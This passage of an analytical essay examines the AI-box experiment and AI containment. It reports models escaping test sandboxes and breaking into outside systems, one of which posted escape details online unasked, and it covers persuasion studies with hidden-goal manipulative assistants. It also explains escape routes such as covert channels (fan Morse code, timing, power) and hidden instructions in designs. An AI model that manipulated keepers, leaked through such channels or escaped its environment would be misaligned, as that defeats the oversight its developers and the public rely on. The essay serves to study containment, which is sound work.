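The stakes may have been too small to make gatekeepers try hard. Another commenter on Datawitch's post suspected that gatekeepers who give in don't really care about winning, or want the publicity for AI safety. This commenter offered to play gatekeeper and bet at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI party with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning should expect to profit. A second commenter offered similar odds. A refusal would be hard to interpret, since an AI party might believe it had a 20 percent chance of winning and still not want to risk $1,000.

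Before playing, four of Tuxedage's opponents estimated the AI's chance of winning at 3, 10, 2 and under 1 percent, and one of the four opened the box. If their forecasts were accurate, there was still about a 15 percent chance of at least one release, so the result is only weak evidence that they were overconfident. After their games, however, SoundLogic, Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper put Tuxedage's chance against an average person at 80 to 90 percent. Tuxedage was less sure, and wondered whether the wins were luck and whether gatekeepers who had paid to play were convincing themselves that the game was worth the money.

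Despite these reasons for caution, the AI party's handicaps are a reason to take the wins seriously. The person playing the AI has only human ability, usually has only a few hours, and faces a gatekeeper who can refuse without giving an argument. Datawitch imagined guarding a real superintelligence in eight-hour shifts, every day. Tuxedage added that a real AI might have months or years to work on a whole staff of possible gatekeepers. A 22 percent win rate for human players would be about as strong a reason not to rely on a box as an 88 percent one, and even 2 percent would be worrying.

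The more important doubt is whether a real keeper might also have opened the box. The gatekeepers knew that no dangerous machine would get out, so they had less reason to refuse. But the pretence also weakened the AI party, because the cures it offered and the threats it made were imaginary. Tuxedage thought threats almost never work in the game, partly because the gatekeeper isn't really afraid. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger, and more games between two humans would not settle it.

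### What AI models can do in a conversation

Researchers no longer need a person to stand in for the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models competed with human persuaders, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes.

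The AI models moved people about 13 points further towards the proposal than the control chat did. Randomly chosen online workers managed 4.7 points, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers managed 7.2. Professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of conversations, managed 6.9. The best result in the first experiment, 8.3 points, came from 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000.

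The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. After eight hours with the tool, these debaters reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader did reliably better than the AI average.

Speed explains much of the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

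In the games, a human AI party types at human speed and so lacks the main advantage that these experiments found. Tuxedage, who complained of being a slow typist, compared the SoundLogic game to speed chess and used a script to keep up the pace, which a real boxed AI would not need. The AI's keepers could slow its replies, as the researchers did, but the slowed AI in the experiments was still as persuasive as champion debaters with coaching.

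In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, at least when it cost them very little.

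Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the policies again, and 2,782 did. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

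The researchers released 24 example conversations and measurements computed from the rest, but withheld the other transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work. They did this to protect participants' privacy and to reduce the risk that someone would use transcripts labeled with their results to train more persuasive models. Outsiders can still check the statistics without the full transcripts.

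### What a second opinion is worth

A gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game may not ask real people for advice. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) measured how much advice can help. Their "warden" is a second AI model that reads the conversation as it happens and privately warns the person when it detects manipulation. It can't block messages or overrule the person's decision.

Each of 120 participants made four decisions with an AI assistant's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present to a board, and what access to give a programming assistant. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests. In the programming task, the goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the participant's home folder. This task is the closest in these studies to opening a box, because the AI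 asks a person for access it doesn't have.

The participant's decision matched the hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. Both figures overstate how many participants were persuaded, because they include any who would have made the same choice without being manipulated. The warden reduced the assistant's success rate by 39 percentage points in the programming task, 45 in the investment task and 19 in the hiring task, though the reduction in hiring was not statistically significant.

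The warnings also made people too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In hiring, the warden too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the decision. Boxing an AI involves the same trade-off, since a keeper who distrusts everything the AI writes gets no use out of it.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models took the participants' place. The warden cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, and a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting still cut it to 13.5 percent. This second result is encouraging for people who will have to guard an AI more capable than any adviser they can trust. But the simulations are a rough guide to human behaviour, because the researchers found that no single model predicted people's decisions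 well.

The experiment gives some support to the view that a lone gatekeeper is an unfairly weak version of a box. Adding an inexpensive adviser that could not intervene roughly halved the manipulator's success. The manipulator still succeeded in nearly a third of cases, even though it was a fast, inexpensive model with only about ten messages.

### Shifting an opinion and breaking a commitment

Neither study shows that an AI could talk a determined gatekeeper into a release. A 13-point shift is an average on a 100-point scale, and somebody who moves from 10 to 23 still opposes the policy. A gatekeeper either releases the AI or doesn't, so being 13 points less reluctant may not change the decision. The closest comparison in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues is with people who opposed a proposal at the start, although unlike a gatekeeper they had not promised anyone to hold their position.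 After talking to the AI, 48 percent of them supported the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

The people in the political experiments also had no reason to resist. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and it is sensible to do so given good evidence. A gatekeeper has decided in advance that no evidence will be enough, and the rules allow them to be as unreasonable as they like. The AI in the experiments persuaded people by giving them many facts, but a gatekeeper can answer any number of facts with "That may be true, but you're staying in." Tuxedage concluded from the January game that logic alone can't win, and that any sufficiently determined gatekeeper could hold out.

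Gatekeepers also know what the other side wants, so they suspect a trick from the first line. Wachowiak and colleagues deliberately mixed honest assistants with manipulative ones to make their participants less likely to suspect one. In the simulations, telling the targeted model to be cautious and look out for manipulation worked about as well as some of the wardens, though several wardens did better. If people respond in the same way, forewarning gives gatekeepers a protection that participants in the human study lacked unless they had a warden.

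In other respects, the AI trying to get out has the easier task. It needs to persuade someone only once, and the effect doesn't have to last. A political campaign needs voters to stay persuaded, but a keeper who has a change of heart after opening the box, as SoundLogic did, can do little about it. The policy conversations were also short, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade by giving information. A boxed AI could spend weeks on one person and would be free to use flattery, lies or emotional pressure, as the people playing the AI did. And if it can do harm through advice that its keepers willingly follow, it doesn't need to make anyone break a commitment.

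A direct test would need people who say publicly that they will refuse, know that the AI's only aim is to get out, and lose a meaningful amount of money if they let it out. Researchers would assign some of them to a current AI model and others to a human playing the AI, keep every log, and report every game regardless of outcome. None of the games since 2002 came close to this, and neither of the 2026 studies recruited people who had committed to refusing.

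## What the experiment assumes about containment

Even a well-run test of that kind would measure only whether a person agrees to open the box. How much that decision matters depends on what the box is. Yudkowsky's rules assume that the AI has a location, that releasing it is a single act, that one person controls that act, that nothing the AI says before its release does harm, that the person is the weakest part of the box, and that the AI's builders want it boxed. Yudkowsky had good reason to fix these assumptions, since he was testing one claim about persuasion, and his case against boxing still holds if most of them are false. Anyone who uses the game as a guide to building a box relies on them much more heavily.

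### A machine behind a door

The dialogue on Yudkowsky's page starts with an AI in "sealed hardware", and the rules make the same assumption. The gatekeeper may not threaten to destroy the AI's hardware before the time is up, a rule that matters only if destroying the hardware would destroy the AI. But an AI is software, which can run in two places at once, so wiping one copy, unlike recapturing an escaped prisoner, may not end the escape. Billy Brown worried about this in 1998, when he imagined the AI giving away programs that contained seeds of itself.

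Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a keeper has resolved to refuse some act, which could be copying a file as easily as opening a door. The argument therefore applies even if the AI has no single location, but a refusal then guarantees less, because a gatekeeper can truthfully report that the machine never left the room and still not know what is running elsewhere.

Release has to be a single act in the game because the players need a result to report. In a working laboratory, staff would rarely face a single decision to release the AI. They might allow it longer answers, then let it read web pages, then run its code on a spare machine, each time for a sensible reason. A vow never to release the AI doesn't rule out any of these steps, and the game's own rules don't count "input-only" web access as a release. The game therefore tests the gatekeeper's resolve when the AI openly asks to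 be let out, which is when that resolve should be strongest.

An AI can also gain control without being released. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes people who stop checking an AI's advice once it has a good record, until nobody feels able to overrule it. He takes one example from Wallach and Allen, two writers on machine ethics, who discuss robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. Soldiers who trust such a robot are in effect already carrying out its orders, and giving it a gun would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. Sotala also cites a 2011 observation by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the result. Following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better. Engineers can make one kind of release depend on a single act,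 for example by building the machine without network hardware, but this doesn't stop officials from doing whatever the machine recommends.

Yudkowsky's rules give a single gatekeeper "sole power over the decision". His broader claim that boxes are unsafe doesn't depend on this rule, because the committee variants showed that adding gatekeepers can make release either harder or easier. The game also includes only one AI, which makes the gatekeeper seem more powerful than they would be in practice, since even a perfect gatekeeper can't control another group's AI. Sotala points out that a cautious group may gain little by confining its AI if another group later builds one and deliberately frees it.

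### The gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint

Yudkowsky never claimed that a boxed AI's words are harmless, but his scoring leaves out the harm they do. If a gatekeeper accepted his nanomanufacturing blueprint, for example, any harm that followed would not count. The reported results therefore look the same as they would if the words were harmless.

Clara runs an AI project. She has promised her board that she will never release the AI, and she means it. The AI offers her a blueprint for a device that assembles cheap solar panels from raw materials, molecule by molecule. She accepts the text file, which arrives over the one channel she left open so that people could receive things like this.

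Her engineers spend months on the design. They simulate it, build it part by part, and confirm that it makes solar panels, but they can't confirm that it will never make anything else. A machine that can assemble matter at that scale can make many things, and whatever designed it understands it far better than they do. Eventually they run out of specific doubts and build one. It works, and the company orders a hundred more.

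A year later, the devices begin making something that wasn't in the description. The AI had hidden a second set of instructions in the design, and the devices can carry them out without further messages from it. Clara cuts the power to the AI and smashes its hardware, but the devices keep running. If the AI had asked her to release it at any time during that year, she would have refused.

Under the 2002 rules, Clara wins, as Anna did with her cancer cure. But in the story, Clara has lost everything the box was meant to protect, even though the AI never got her to break her promise. She accepted a good offer from the AI because she had built it to make good offers.

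Clara could have restricted what came through the channel. She could have refused all blueprints, but then the AI would have been of little use to her. Or she could have accepted only what her engineers could check completely, which might have worked for a narrow range of requests. Neither restriction involves her decision about whether to release the AI. More resolve would not have helped, since she had plenty, and a second gatekeeper with a second key would have helped only if that person could see what was wrong with the blueprint.

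A little arithmetic shows how much the game leaves out. Let *r* be the chance that a gatekeeper releases a dangerous AI, and let *h* be the chance that an AI still in its box does equal harm through something it hands over. If every release of a dangerous AI ends in disaster, the total chance of disaster is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *h*.

The game provides evidence only about *r*. Nobody knows either number, but suppose *r* is 5 percent and *h* is 30 percent, which makes the total 33.5 percent. Using much more stubborn gatekeepers, who cut *r* to 1 percent, would lower the total only to about 31 percent. Halving *h* instead would lower it to about 19 percent.

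The game therefore understates the danger of a boxed AI. Yudkowsky was arguing that boxes are unsafe, but he gave up what may be the easiest way out, so a release under those rules is stronger evidence for his conclusion. A refusal doesn't show that a real box would have contained the AI.

The omission is less helpful to someone who wants to know what to guard. The reported results cover only which gatekeepers let the AI out, which didn't, and how determined they were. The players could play another hundred games without learning what gatekeepers accept from an AI. Researchers who design oracles have had to take the content of answers more seriously, and *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes an oracle that is certain to be shut down before anyone reads its answer, so that it has no motive to manipulate the reader.

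### Whether the keeper is the weak point

The pessimist in Yudkowsky's dialogue thinks it makes no difference how secure the box is, because the keeper will give in before the security fails. In the game, the gatekeeper is the weakest part of the box by default, because the AI party can't win by attacking anything else.

Yudkowsky's argument requires the keeper to be weak enough to let the AI out, but it doesn't require the keeper to be weaker than the hardware and software. If the software is easier to beat than the keeper, the box is even less safe than he said, but for a different reason and with a different remedy, since training the keeper won't repair the software. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which treats a box mainly as a tool for studying AI programs safely, lists three threats: leaks of information, social engineering (tricking people into giving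 access) and cyberattacks from inside the container. Persuasion is part of only one of these, social engineering. Yudkowsky's own list in 1998 had also included threats other than persuasion, but he set them aside when he designed the game.

Events in 2026 partly tested this assumption. In April, Anthropic reported in its system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview that an earlier version of the model had escaped from a secured test computer after a simulated user told it to try. In July, OpenAI (2026) and then Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models in security tests had broken into real systems belonging to outside organisations.

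Neither company describes anyone being talked into anything. In the April case, the model had been assigned to escape, and the researcher running the test learned of the escape from an unexpected email. In the July cases at Anthropic, a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the internet connection open. Neither firm knew this, and the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Control of the box was split between the two organisations, and nobody at either decided to open it. OpenAI's models used technical means to get out of a test environment that the company called "highly isolated".

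The people in these cases failed by not noticing things. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. Two of the three affected organisations had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes a later report in which OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If "the human is the weakest part" covers the people who configure a box and read its logs, the assumption holds up fairly well. In the game it means a person who gives in to an argument. Nothing in these incidents supports that version, and a gatekeeper who resists persuasion still can't guard a connection that nobody knows is open.

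The incidents don't refute it either. The tests were designed to measure hacking ability and didn't include a keeper for the model to argue with, so they would mostly turn up hacking. The companies had also turned off some of their usual safeguards in the July tests to measure what the models could do. Anthropic reported that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape or copy itself elsewhere in any of its three incidents. The models were working on assigned tasks. An AI that wanted to leave and found no flaw in the software might well try to persuade its keepers next.

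The April case also shows how hard it has become to say where an AI is. The model didn't run on the computer it escaped from. Its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, were on a separate and better protected system. Anthropic says that the model showed no ability to reach them, and that the incident therefore doesn't demonstrate a full escape. That is fair if a full escape means a model that can run independently of its makers. But without being asked, the model also posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, covers only this posting, since the escape was part of the test. By that reckoning, containment failed when the model published the text, though the model itself never moved.

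### Whether developers want a box

The experiment assumes that the gatekeeper wants to keep the AI in the box, or at least gains by doing so. Yudkowsky granted this premise because his opponents, who proposed the box, held it, but his own argument doesn't depend on it. If developers don't want to confine their AIs, it hardly matters whether a determined gatekeeper could keep one in.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "They won't." They grant that containing an AI is easy if nobody wants anything from it. Its makers could bury the computers in concrete and never go near them, which would make the AI "safe, but useless". But people build AI to get cures and inventions, and asking it for a new technology gives it a great deal of influence over the world. Even if the AI may speak to only one person, Alice, it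 can act on the world through her if she builds what it designs without fully understanding it.

This is Clara's case again. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people often mistake their argument for the claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They think it probably could, but Alice is dangerous even if nobody manipulates her. The game may have encouraged this mistake, since its rules exclude the kind of help that Alice gives.

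The game appears only in a footnote on their page. According to the footnote, the gatekeeper bet $20, Yudkowsky bet nothing, and the gatekeeper lost and paid. In the 2002 account, only Yudkowsky's money was at risk. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument about Alice, but it shows how much the evidence from the games depends on the players' own recollections.

Yudkowsky and Soares call boxing "quaint", because laboratories let their AIs browse the internet, run code and read users' email. They say that even AIs denied internet access during training are on computers that have it. They argue that connected AIs make more money and that a company that kept its AI tightly confined would lose out to a more reckless competitor. Vinge predicted in 1993 that machines bound by rules strict enough to make them safe would similarly lose out to less restricted ones.

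Competition was also the first of four reasons Sotala gave in 2016 why someone might release an AI on purpose. The others were sympathy for the AI, confidence that it was safe, and desperation. A dying person, or the losing side in a war, might free a dangerous AI for even a small chance of rescue. Sotala expected the risk of an expensive malfunction to hold back established companies more than startups. But he noted that firms already trusted automated trading with enormous sums, even though a glitch had cost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million in 2012.

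Confidence is the reason closest to the plan in Yudkowsky's dialogue, and Anthropic followed something like that plan with Claude Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, the company kept the first deployable version out of the internal tools in which a model can act on its own, and let only a small group test it. Meanwhile, staff ran about a dozen sets of checks, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals its makers would reject. The company's research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

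Those leaders had much better evidence than the gatekeeper in the game, who has only the AI's word. Yet Anthropic later wrote that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first used them internally. Its automated tests did not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the worst behaviour occurred. The company also says that it came to use the model broadly because it seemed so reliable, often with more access and less human involvement than it had given earlier models. So careful people can let an AI out of the box because of good test results and still be wrong about the risk, even if the AI never argued for its release.

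"Quaint" does go too far, because companies still box their models for some purposes. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. OpenAI accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". According to Axios, it was still pausing some work in late August and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Developers evidently want a box while they test something dangerous, but not for the finished product, because customers are paying for what it can do when connected.

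### What a keeper could safely accept

A sealed AI can be useful only if it can produce something that people can both use and fully check. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* responds to the argument that nobody could safely get decisive help from an AI with the wrong goals, and suggests mathematics as such an output. The boxed AI would receive only problems with an exact mathematical statement. It would have to support its answers with interactive proofs, exchanges that let a weaker party verify a stronger party's claims.

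Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue named after the standard axioms of mathematics, describes a stricter design. People choose a theorem in advance, the AI writes a proof, and a simple program checks it and outputs a 1 or a 0. Thermite then destroys the apparatus. The dialogue's sceptic, who speaks for the institute that supports Yudkowsky's work, agrees that this might be safe, "but unfortunately it's now useless". When the other speaker suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the sceptic asks how that would save the world.

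The Riemann hypothesis is no longer a hypothetical example. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two groups that work on computer-checked mathematics, endorsed it the next day. The problem had been open since 1859 and carried a $1 million prize, so such an output is not useless. But the sceptic asked whether the answer would help prevent a catastrophe from AI, and by that more demanding standard the proof changes little.

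The proof was also not produced in a box, since Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Ideas passed between them over a much wider channel than a single 1 or 0. Still, the proof shows that people can rely on an AI's work without trusting the AI, as long as they can state exactly what they want and have a program that checks it. Clara's engineers could test whether the device made solar panels, but they had no program to check that it did nothing harmful, because nobody knows how to write that condition as a theorem.

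## Sealing the outputs: containment as a problem of leaks

Clara kept her AI locked up but still lost, because the blueprint got out through the channel she had left open. A keeper needs to know what information leaves the box, by which routes, and how much. Computer scientists had been working on this problem since 1973, for programs that were not thought to be intelligent.

### Lampson's confinement problem

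In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, set out the problem of running somebody else's program on private data without letting the program pass that data on. Suppose a customer gives her income figures to a tax program owned by another company. She can stop it from reading her other files, but it needs the income figures to do its work, and it could send them to its owner. She would probably never know about such a leak, whereas a mistake in her tax would give her evidence for a complaint.

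Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could remember the figures until its owner next used it, write them to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also encode them in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. Other leaks are harder to spot. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program can therefore send ones and zeros by opening and closing a file in a pattern while a second program keeps trying to open the same file, even though neither writes anything in it. A program can also signal to another on the same machine by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, which changes how fast the other program runs.

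Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, because they are "not intended for information transfer at all". Shmatikov, in the university lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, adds power consumption to the examples and describes timing channels, which carry information by *when* something happens. These channels are noisy, because other programs also affect the machine's speed. But Lampson noted that a suitable code will get a message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero, although a smaller effect makes the message take longer.

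The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even an innocent request to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the program should keep no memory between uses, and that any program it calls must be either trusted or also confined. The customer, not the program, should determine what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, she can work out the bill herself from a published price list, while the operating system hides the program's real pattern of work by slowing it down or adding pointless disk operations. If this is too inefficient and she can accept a small leak, the system can limit how much information each channel carries.

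These measures work only on channels that somebody has thought of. Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. The internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular left open in 2026 was a much cruder channel than any he described, and both organisations missed it.

Lampson's problem also differs from the AI box because his rules protect the customer from everyone else, while the program may tell her anything. In an AI box the customer is the keeper, and the greatest danger may lie in what the AI tells her. A perfect solution to the confinement problem would have let the AI give Clara the whole blueprint and only prevented it from sending the blueprint to anyone else.

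### Applying the idea to AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, brought Lampson's rules into the debate about AI. His essay *The AI containment problem* treats the text terminal as a legitimate channel and the processor's cooling fan as a possible covert one, because an AI that controlled the fan could use it to send Morse code. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, which Yampolskiy wrote with James Babcock and János Kramár, adds that an AI might send signals by varying its power consumption or hide messages in the images it produces.

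A covert message needs a receiver. Lampson's program has an owner outside who can know the code in advance, but a boxed AI may have no such partner. *Guidelines* warns about people who don't work on the AI and wouldn't understand what they were being asked to do, since an action that frees it might look as harmless as plugging something in. Another copy of the same AI could also be a good receiver, because it might arrive at the same code independently.

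The philosopher David Chalmers considered cutting off conversation altogether. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he imagined creating AIs inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and watching them until it was clear whether they were benign. He called this ideal the leakproof singularity. The simulation would contain no "red pills", which let people leave a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of an earlier talk by Chalmers, the AIs must also be unable to see how their observers react, because they could learn from those reactions how to manipulate the observers.

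Chalmers called a truly leakproof singularity "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that has no effect on us is no use to us, and information leaks out as soon as anyone looks into the simulation. Observers can learn a lot this way. If an AI scratches a circuit diagram on a simulated wall, they have the diagram. Chalmers added that an AI with enough knowledge of human psychology could behave in its simulated world in whatever way would make the observers want to release it, so a leakproof design would also have to keep information from leaking in.

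He still thought the ideal was worth approximating for early systems, which he expected to be easier to contain. He also considered a virtual world almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body. If the AIs turned out badly, researchers could leave them in isolation or slow down the simulation. Switching it off might be unacceptable, because that would be "a form of genocide" if the AIs were conscious.

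An oracle AI can only talk to people. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling one and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle as remaining dangers, but describes oracles as "strictly safer than general AIs". This is true if we compare the same AI with and without other ways of acting, since a general AI can give any answer an oracle can. But oracles may not be safer in practice, because keepers who believe an oracle is safe may ask it for more and check its answers less.

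Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, responded to Chalmers with a protocol that was meant to delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. The protocol restricts the keepers to "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the AI. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, exactly one of which works, and needs three years to develop and test each. The AI says which to try first. The cure arrives after three years if the AI is honest and after six if it lies. Choosing by coin toss would take four and a half years on average, so an honest AI saves an average of a year and a half, and a malicious one can delay the cure no longer than an unlucky toss could.

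Yampolskiy also wanted all dealings with the AI to go through unintelligent programs that have no power to release it. The person at the terminal could then no longer open the box, so Yudkowsky's game, which Yampolskiy considered unscientific, would no longer be possible. But somebody must be able to change those programs, and a clever AI might exploit a simple one. Safe questions are also hard to find, because making sure that either answer is acceptable takes most of the work needed to answer the question.

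The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a different approach in a 2010 post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is encrypted too. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki page by Ruby and Multicore on the Alignment Forum, lists encrypting parts of an AI in this way among the known boxing strategies. It also lists periodically resetting the AI's memory, which resembles Lampson's rule against memory.

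In principle, encryption deals with covert channels very well. The computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the hidden data are, so its fan noise and power use reveal nothing about them. Someone who copied the machine's memory would get only scrambled numbers. But the keepers have to decrypt the answer before they can use it, and a decrypted blueprint is as dangerous as one that was never encrypted.

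Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted containers that research teams could use in practice. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they expect prudent teams to test an AI extensively before using it. Their later guidelines don't present containment as a long-term solution, and they explain that disconnecting the computer from the internet isn't enough, because the AI could still falsify its tests, interfere with the monitoring, or hide something in the hardware that survives until the next run. They therefore recommend several different kinds of barrier, so that a flaw in one doesn't open the whole container. Turchin borrowed a similar scheme of several levels of defence from the safety engineering of nuclear power plants.

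| Design | What it lets out | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Lampson's confined program | Any result, but only to the customer | Leaks to anyone else |
| Chalmers's leakproof world | Whatever observers can see | Conversation and direct action |
| Oracle AI | Answers to questions | All other actions |
| Yampolskiy's safe questions | A choice between options that people prepared | Free text, and release by the person at the terminal |
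| Christiano's cryptographic box | Whatever the key holder decrypts | Signals to anyone without the key |
| Layered container in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* | Test results and permitted output | Tampering with tests, monitors and hardware |

### Counting the bits

The idea of safe questions can lead to measuring a box by how little information leaves it. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount in a choice between two equally likely answers. A channel that carries *n* bits can deliver any one of 2ⁿ different messages.

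Suppose an AI types 3,000 words in a two-hour chat, or about 15,000 characters. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which makes roughly 15,000 bits. The number of possible messages, 2 to the power of 15,000, has 4,516 digits. If the AI may only answer twenty yes-or-no questions, it can send 20 bits, which still allows 1,048,576 different messages.

These figures leave out covert channels. If the AI can delay each of its twenty answers by zero to seven whole seconds, each delay carries three bits, because there are eight to choose from. Together the delays carry another 60 bits, three times as much as the answers themselves. The keepers can close this channel by releasing all the answers together at a fixed time.

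A tight limit blocks anything long. If an AI's weights fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, it would need 400 billion sessions to send them out 20 bits at a time. A blueprint or a useful program wouldn't fit into twenty yes-or-no answers either. The limit can also let the keepers consider every possible message in advance. With a single yes-or-no question, they only have to decide what they would do after each answer. With twenty questions, there are 1,048,576 combinations of answers, which would take two years to consider at one minute each without a break, and with 15,000 bits the keepers could never finish.

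However, fewer bits mean fewer possible messages and set no limit on the harm that one message can do. If *M* is the set of messages that the box permits, and *H*(*m*) is the harm that follows when the keepers receive message *m*, the worst case is

max *H*(*m*), over all *m* in *M*.

Removing messages from *M* lowers this maximum only if the most harmful ones are among those removed. Suppose Clara had forbidden the AI to output blueprints, but then asked it whether a blueprint from another laboratory was safe to build. A false "yes" is one bit long and could be just as disastrous, because the dangerous design is already outside the box and she will build it if the AI approves. Likewise, twenty bits are far too few to describe a complicated new molecule, but enough to pick one out of a catalogue of a million.

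Yampolskiy's question about the two cures is safe because people selected the two options and would accept either. Limiting the AI to a short answer helps mainly by keeping it from adding anything else. But twenty such two-option decisions may each look harmless even though one combination of answers would be disastrous. Coin tosses would produce that combination about once in a million attempts, while an AI that understood how the decisions interacted could choose it on the first attempt.

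*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* includes a stricter version in which the system securely shuffles the yes-or-no answers before anyone sees them. Shuffling destroys any message encoded in their order. But the keepers still need to know which answer belongs to which question, and once they do, they can again distinguish all 1,048,576 combinations.

A limit also has to hold over time. Twenty bits a day come to 7,300 bits in a year, nearly half as much as the two-hour chat. Resetting the AI each night makes it harder to send a long message in instalments, but the keepers still remember earlier answers. If the daily answers turn out to be valuable, the keepers will be tempted to allow longer ones.

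### Why no checker works on every program

Longer answers would be less worrying if the keepers could reliably test each one for harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no such test can work for every program. Their proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

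Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for all programs, whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

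Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a similar checker for harm. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running that program on that input will harm people. They then took an arbitrary program *T* with an input *I*, and built a larger program that does two things in order:

1. It runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world so that this step can't hurt anyone.
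2. It runs a routine that definitely harms people.

The larger program reaches its second step only if *T* stops, so it is harmful if and only if *T* stops. Applying the harm checker to the larger program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops, and the same method would work for every other program. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the harm checker is impossible too.

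Suppose *T* searches the odd numbers for a perfect one, a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors (as 6 is the sum of 1, 2 and 3), and stops if it finds one. To decide whether the larger program is dangerous, the checker would have to settle whether any odd perfect number exists. Everybody can see what the harmful part does, so the only difficulty is predicting whether the program will ever reach it.

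To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program described in its input and that at least one of its possible actions would harm people. Given those assumptions, no procedure can decide for every input whether even this one AI will cause harm.

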